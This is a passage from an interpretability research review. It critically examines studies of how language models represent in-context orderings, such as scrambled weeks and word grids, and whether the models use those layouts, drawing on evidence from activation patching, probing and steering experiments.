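To test whether the new layout affects the answer, David and Fomin used activation patching on one-step questions. For example, a prompt might set the order Wednesday, Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Sunday, Friday, Tuesday and ask what comes one step after Wednesday, which is Monday. They would then replace the activation at "Wednesday" in the question with one for "Thursday" under the same rule. The model should answer Sunday if it follows the new order and Friday if it follows the calendar.

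In Gemma-31B, the patched answer followed the new order for all 42 ordered pairs of days in each of two scrambles. When the prompt stated the normal calendar instead, the same kind of patch always gave the calendar successor. In both cases, the other order's successor appeared at about the chance rate of 14%. Random vectors of the same length had no effect beyond chance. Qwen-27B gave the same result.

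This is good evidence that later layers get the starting day from the activation at the weekday, and that the rule in the prompt determines what comes next. David and Fomin go further and call the new layout "a computation, not a lookup", since a fixed table in the model's parameters would give the same answer under both rules. The result rules out a fixed table, but the prompt also contains a table, and looking up the next day there would produce the same pattern.

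David and Fomin also didn't patch the new layout. They replaced the activation at the weekday, where they had found the calendar order, but the new order appears at the last token. Because they replaced the whole activation, the experiment can't show which part of it mattered. They acknowledge that the patch locates the effect but doesn't identify the direction that carries it, and they leave steering around the new ring to later work.

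The results for Qwen-9B suggest that a model may not need the new ring. Its layout of the days at the last token scored 0.10 for the new order and 0.44 for the calendar, yet patching gave the new order's successor 89% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the layout score covers questions of one to six steps and the patch covers only one. The patch also worked best at an early layer, where writing the activation one token away from the weekday could have a similar effect. Even so, the model usually gave the right successor under the new rule, although its layout still followed the calendar more closely.

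### Finding the answer in the list

Language models are good at this kind of retrieval. The induction circuits that Arditi studied find where a word appeared earlier and copy what followed it. A numbered list puts a line break and a number between one day and the next, so the circuit would need to be slightly more flexible, but the task is otherwise very similar.

Models can also find an item by its place in a list. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models facts such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear." and recorded how the activation at the last token changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. Averaging this change over many lists gives a vector from the first fact to the second. Zhou then added the vector to the activation for a question about the first fact in a new list, with different names and foods. If the vector represents a place in the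 list, the model should answer with the new list's second food.

Zhou tested this with four facts and every change of place between them. Qwen2.5-7B gave the intended answer 84% of the time, Gemma-3-4B 54% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 36%. Random vectors of the same length succeeded in at most 0.01% of cases. The vectors followed the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of cases like this, where the two places differ, the activation was closer to the average for the fact's place than for the name's.

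This is a plausible alternative explanation for both the imposed layout and the patch. In lists of up to eight facts, the list positions formed an ordered chain in the activations, with later positions closer together. If a model represents weekdays in a list the same way, its last-token activations will follow the new order just because they record which position in the list to look at.

Averaging over one to six steps wouldn't remove that layout. In a seven-day week, those six answers are every day except the one in the question. If the last token contained only the answer's place in the list, each centroid would be the average of the other six places. Subtracting the overall mean would leave the original layout reflected through its centre and six times smaller, so the RSA score would be the same.

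Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that place in a list is only one of the cues that models use. In lists of 20 groups of items, place controlled the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from nearby places, so neighbours seem to have overlapping representations. The models also used the name in the question to find its partner, and a pointer to the answer itself.

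Retrieval by place doesn't explain everything that David and Fomin observed. A chain has two separate ends, but Gemma-31B's layout partly closed into a ring even when the prompt stated the link between the last and first days only by position number. Zhou tested lists of facts rather than weekdays or cycles, and ran the main experiments on models with only 4 to 8 billion parameters. The explanation is strongest for the one-step patch, where the successor is the next item in the list, so the model can find it without a ring.

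### More than one step

Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B answered every one-step question correctly under the new order. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy over one to six steps averaged 57% and 44%, respectively. With equal numbers of questions at each length, that works out to about 48% and 33% for two to six steps. On the normal calendar, both were nearly perfect.

If a model answered by moving around the new ring, two steps should be only slightly harder than one. In Gemma-31B, accuracy fell with more steps even though the ring stayed about equally clear, with scores between about 0.67 and 0.88, so a clear ring is not enough for correct answers.

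Prompting the models to work through the order one step at a time raised accuracy to 100% in Gemma-31B and 99% in Qwen-27B. David and Fomin take this to mean that the models build the whole structure before answering but can only move along it one step at a time. However, repeatedly finding the next item in the list would produce the same improvement, even without building the whole structure first.

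The models have some ability to skip ahead. When David and Fomin replaced the activation at the number of steps with one from a different number, the answer changed to match the new number every time in Gemma-31B and 96% of the time in Qwen-27B. They included only questions the model had answered correctly with both numbers, so this shows that the number affects the answer when the model succeeds. The model could be using the number to count places in the list or to turn around a ring.

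The failures also don't prove that there is no ring. Llama-3.1-8B has a clear ring of weekdays but answers ordinary calendar questions by adding numbers, so a model can have a ring and still calculate in another way.

### Why rules and examples gave different results

Park and colleagues found that the calendar ring was still larger than the shuffled ring after hundreds of examples, and that the shuffled ring lay in smaller components. David and Fomin found almost the reverse. They suggest that the difference comes from using a stated rule and from reading the activation at the end of the prompt, but the two studies also differed in several other ways.

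| Factor | Shuffled week from examples | Scrambled week from a rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompt contains | Random pairs of neighbouring days | The complete order, with no examples |
| Readout position | The weekdays themselves | Last token of the prompt |
| Measure | Plots of principal components | RSA, using all directions |
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B, tuned to follow instructions |
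| Larger layout | Calendar | New order |

The readout position is the explanation with the best evidence, because changing it changes the result within a single prompt. Gemma-31B kept the calendar order at the weekday even when a rule redefined the order, and Park and colleagues also measured at the weekday. The two setups don't match exactly, because a weekday in Park and colleagues' prompts is often also where the model has to predict the next weekday.

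The measure probably matters less. PCA and RSA both reflect the largest differences between the days, so a calendar ring that fills the top two components should also get a high RSA score, though RSA could still miss the smaller ring.

Model size affects how well a stated rule works. When the prompt stated a new order, Llama-3.1-8B showed almost no sign of it at the last token, although its predictions followed the shuffled week after enough examples. If rules were always more effective than examples, we would expect the opposite. However, the two results come from different versions of the model. Park and colleagues used the base model, while David and Fomin used the version tuned to follow instructions.

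The clearest direct comparison of rules and examples measures accuracy, not layout. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked models to apply a rule such as "move two places down" to words arranged on a grid. When the models had to infer a four-by-four grid from a random walk, they were right about 40% of the time. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some were right more than 75% of the time. Stating a structure can therefore make it much easier to use, at least for the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models they tested.

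Rules and examples can also work together. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a model was told that it was "opposite day". A direction that had separated factual answers from false ones then reversed, especially after a few examples of opposite answers. Text that follows a rule can also change how a model applies it. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) reports that when a model was given a new meaning for a word, its predictions depended on how well the next sentence fitted that meaning, so it neither followed the new meaning rigidly nor ignored it. David and Fomin's prompts contain nothing after the rule that conflicts with it, so they may show the effect of a rule at its strongest.

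### Experiments that would decide

Neither study tested examples in a model as large as Gemma-31B, or followed the examples with a question and took the readout at the question's last token. A direct test would give Gemma-31B the same scrambled week once as a rule and once as pairs of neighbours, and end both prompts with the same question. If the new order dominated at the last token in both cases but not at the weekday, the readout position would explain most of the disagreement. If the new order dominated only after the rule, the way the prompt sets the order would matter regardless of readout position.

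Distinguishing retrieval from use of the ring requires a different patch. David and Fomin took their replacement activations from prompts with the same order, so a day's name, its place in the list and its successor all led to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoided this problem by using two lists in which each cue leads to a different answer.

Their design would also work for weekdays. The first prompt would give the earlier order, Wednesday, Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Sunday, Friday, Tuesday, and the question "What follows Wednesday?" The second would give the order Tuesday, Saturday, Friday, Wednesday, Monday, Thursday, Sunday, and the question "What follows Monday?" An experimenter would copy the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first. If that activation encoded the name "Monday", the answer would be Saturday, which follows Monday in the first list.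 If it encoded Monday's position, fifth, the answer would be Friday, the sixth day in the first list. If it already encoded the second prompt's answer, the answer would be Thursday.

Even a clear result for place wouldn't show that the circular arrangement matters, because the model could treat the seven places as separate labels. To test whether it matters, an experimenter would have to move the last-token activation around the new ring without changing anything else and check whether the answers follow the new order. Removing the ring's directions would show whether the model needs them. Ransome did this for the grid learned from examples, but nobody has tried it with an order set by a rule.

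## Whether a layout learned from the prompt is put to use

After a long enough walk through a grid of words, a model's activations form the grid and the model predicts the next word well. The layout could still be useless for any task except continuing the walk. Lepori and colleagues call a layout deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there. They call it inert if a researcher can read it from the activations but the model doesn't use it. A layout is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it for tasks other than the one that produced it.

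The test for flexible use covered four models tuned to follow instructions: Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each layout was a grid or a line of 16 or 25 words.

### The same walk in a message and in a reply

A chat model reads a conversation with special markers between the user's messages and its own replies. Lepori and colleagues put the word sequence either in the user's message or in a prefilled reply, where the experimenter writes the opening words and the model continues. They then tested whether the model gave a valid next word.

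The models did so reliably when the sequence was in the prefilled reply but struggled when it was in the user's message, even though only a few tokens separated the last word from the answer.

A poorer layout doesn't explain the difference. Lepori and colleagues measured the layouts with Dirichlet energy, and also with the correlation between how far apart two words' activations are and how many steps separate the words on the grid or line. Both measures were about the same in the two formats, with layouts slightly better in the user's message. Lengthening the sequence to 1,500 words didn't help.

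The difference may come from copying by induction heads, which retrieve whatever followed the current token earlier in the prompt. In a prefilled reply, the current token is the last word of the walk, so copying works immediately. After a user's message, the current token is part of the formatting, and the model first has to find the last word. The experiment therefore shows that a clear layout isn't enough for a correct prediction, but not that the models were using the layout when their predictions were right.

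### A jump across the grid

In the second task, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modeling, the prompt begins with a walk and then gives pairs of words that follow an unstated rule not shown in the walk, such as "each word leads to the word two places below it". The prompt ends with a new word, and the model has to supply its partner.

On the four-by-four grid, the models answered correctly about 40% of the time, whether the rule moved one place down or two. For the one-place rule, picking at random among the neighbours seen in the walk would be correct 33% of the time.

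A model could get about 40% of answers right on the two-place rule by guessing. The rule takes each of the eight words in the top two rows to a word in the bottom two. Six of these pairs served as examples and the first word of a seventh was the question, which together took up 13 of the 16 words. A model that guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time. If it also knew which half of the grid each word was in, it would have two left and be right half the time. An accuracy of 40% is therefore weak evidence that the models used the grid at all.

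Accuracy is much higher when the coordinates are stated, above 75% for some models, so at least those models can work out the rule from a few examples.

### Where the layout fades

Lepori and colleagues then compared the layout in two parts of the same prompt, the last stretch of the walk and the example pairs. They averaged each word's activations within each part and calculated the normalised Dirichlet energy of each set of averages. The energy was higher in the example pairs, so the words there followed the grid less closely.

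The layout exists in the walk, and some of the models can infer the rule when the positions are available to them. Together, these results suggest that the models fail because the positions learned from the walk do not carry over to the words in the examples.

Attention makes this step difficult because, at each layer, a token can read only what earlier tokens hold at that same layer. If the grid becomes clear only in late layers, it can't reach the example words before then, and the model has little computation left for comparing pairs and applying a rule. Lepori and colleagues speculate that making the layout available to earlier layers would help.

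The evidence for this account is indirect. The layout may fade in the examples simply because different tokens come before the words there. In a walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour on the grid, so a head that copies from the preceding token helps to build the grid. In an example pair, the preceding token is a label or punctuation. The model also might not need the grid at the example words if it could look up their positions in the walk. The test with stated coordinates lets the model do arithmetic on written numbers, which may be easier than applying the same rule to positions encoded in its activations. A more direct test would copy each word's activation from the walk into the examples and check whether accuracy rises.

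### Reasoning models from 2025

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so they could reconstruct the grid in text even if their activations didn't carry it forward. In February 2026, Lepori and colleagues published tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 on sequences of 1,500 words or pairs. Several did much better than the open-weight models when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

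The two Gemini models had near-perfect accuracy when the prompt stated the coordinates, so they too could infer the rule. When Lepori and colleagues asked them to describe the structure behind a walk, the models usually, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. This test was lenient, because a description counted as correct even if it put every word in the wrong place. In a separate test, telling the models the size of the grid improved their accuracy on the jumps but did not make it perfect.

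Written reasoning didn't always help. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its accuracy, but switching reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised accuracy substantially. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash may then have relied on a layout in its activations instead of a faulty written reconstruction.

### Worked examples from other grids

All four of those models date from 2025, and later models can do much better. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave models complete worked examples before the question. Each example had its own walk, pairs and correct answer, and placed the words differently on the grid. The model could therefore learn the kind of task from the examples, but not where any word belonged in the final grid.

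With 32 worked examples, GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% on jumps of two places. It could not reason in writing, because reasoning was switched off and answers were limited to 16 tokens, but the prompt did list the permitted words. Worked examples also helped Gemini-3.8-Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and six open-weight models. Even examples from grids of a different shape helped the Qwen3 models.

Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar on the open-weight models. They gave the models three earlier rounds of the task and kept each word's place the same throughout, but accuracy stayed poor. Each round had only three pairs, so the number and form of the examples may matter a great deal.

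Some of the improvement comes from ruling out wrong answers. Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the final walk, which removed the information about neighbours but kept the same words. The Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters were nearly as accurate as before. The three closed models did clearly worse, so they must have been using the order of the walk. In a separate analysis of the four-by-four grid, worked examples made models more likely to choose one of the three unused words, and more likely to choose the right one of the three. The improvement in choosing the right one was modest in Llama-3.2-3B and substantial in the closed models.

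Matsutani and colleagues also probed the open-weight models for which words are neighbours. The probe worked about equally well with and without worked examples, so the improvement didn't come from a clearer grid. The grid kept its shape but moved to other directions. In the last layer of Qwen3-4B, the squared cosines of the principal angles between the probe's planes with 0 and 16 worked examples averaged 0.19. Between 16 and 32 examples, the average was 0.88, so the plane had almost stopped changing.

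The grid also became clearer in the final example pairs, where Lepori and colleagues had found it fading. This fits their account but doesn't show that the clearer grid caused the better answers.

To test whether the models used the grid, Matsutani and colleagues erased it from the words of the final walk. If h is a word's activation, h̄ the average over all the words, and Π the projection onto the probe's subspace, the edit is

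h ← h − Π(h − h̄)

The edit moves every word's activation to the same point within the subspace and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers fitted a new probe and repeated the edit 20 times, then compared the damage with the damage from editing random directions. The table gives the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer on the four-by-four grid, where a fall of 0.1 makes the answer about 10% less likely.

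| Model | Grid erased, no worked examples | Random directions, no worked examples | Grid erased, 16 worked examples | Random directions, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

When the prompt includes worked examples, the damage from erasing the grid grows relative to the damage from erasing random directions. This holds in all 15 combinations of model and layout, and the increase is statistically significant in 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that the examples make the models rely more on the grid. But the relative increase comes mostly from the control, because the damage from erasing random directions fell in all 15 cases, while the damage from erasing the grid rose in eight and fell in seven.

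If worked examples make a model harder to disrupt in general, but erasing the grid does as much damage as before, then the model relies on the grid more. Even so, the effects are small, and the erasure was far from complete. At layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, with 16 worked examples, erasure lowered a new probe's score only from 0.76 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance.

The best evidence that a model uses the grid for jumps is therefore the accuracy of closed models, whose activations outside researchers can't examine. Open models seem to depend much more on elimination.

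### Moving the next word of a walk

Interventions give clearer results when the model is tested on the same task that created the layout. Park and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B only to continue the sequence, and moved the last word's top principal components to another word's position. Besides the ring and the square grid, they tested a hexagonal grid of 30 words. On the hexagonal grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the other word 7% of the time without the change, 30% with two components changed and 42% with three. Random changes had no such effect on any of the layouts. Park and colleagues call the method rudimentary and conclude that the components have some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions.

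Wurgaft and colleagues controlled the prediction more precisely. The task was again to predict the next word, this time in walks through a five-by-five grid and a nine-by-nine cylinder. They averaged the activations at the last word of the walk for each position, then fitted a smooth two-dimensional surface through the averages. This surface is equivalent to the curve they drew through the weekdays, but with two coordinates instead of one.

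Moving the activation along one coordinate of the grid's surface shifted the predictions smoothly up or down a column, and moving it along the other shifted them along a row. When the activation moved in a straight line between two positions instead, the predictions jumped from one end to the other. The two dimensions of the grid therefore have separate effects on the output, at least when the activation stays on the surface.

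Distances along the surface also had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along a matching surface fitted to the model's outputs. For straight-line distances between activations, the correlation was 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. The 0.99 correlation is weaker evidence than the steering, because the researchers used the known layout to set the coordinates of both surfaces.

### How a layout can work for one task and fail for another

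In both sets of interventions, the researchers changed the activation at the last word of the walk and read the next prediction. The model didn't have to carry the layout to another part of the prompt, compare pairs or infer a rule. The interventions could succeed even if the model fails on jumps, and a simple mechanism could produce both results.

Suppose each word's activation contains a blend of its neighbours' identities, as it would if attention heads copied from the preceding word throughout the walk. A PCA plot of these blends would show a grid. The layout would also control the output, since replacing one word's blend with another's would move the prediction to the other word's neighbours, and sliding gradually between blends would move it gradually. But the model would be poor at jumps, even though it continued walks well, because a blend wouldn't record which neighbour is above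 and which is below, and it needn't include the word two places away.

It isn't known whether Llama-3.1-8B works this way. The steering experiments used that model, and Lepori and colleagues used Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, so differences between the models could also explain some of the contrast. Running both tests on one model, with the same grid, would remove that doubt.

The same gap exists for the shuffled week. Park and colleagues showed that Llama learns to name the neighbours of Monday in the new order, the task set by the examples. They didn't ask which day comes two places after Monday. A prompt could list pairs of neighbours from the shuffled week, give a few examples of a two-day jump, and then ask about another day. The example jumps would have to show which way to go round the ring, since the pairs run in both directions. The researcher would also need to choose questions that the ordinary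 calendar would answer differently, and check how often a model could succeed by elimination alone. If the model passed, erasing the ring learned from the prompt from the weekday activations would show whether the model had used it or had found the answer by following the listed pairs.
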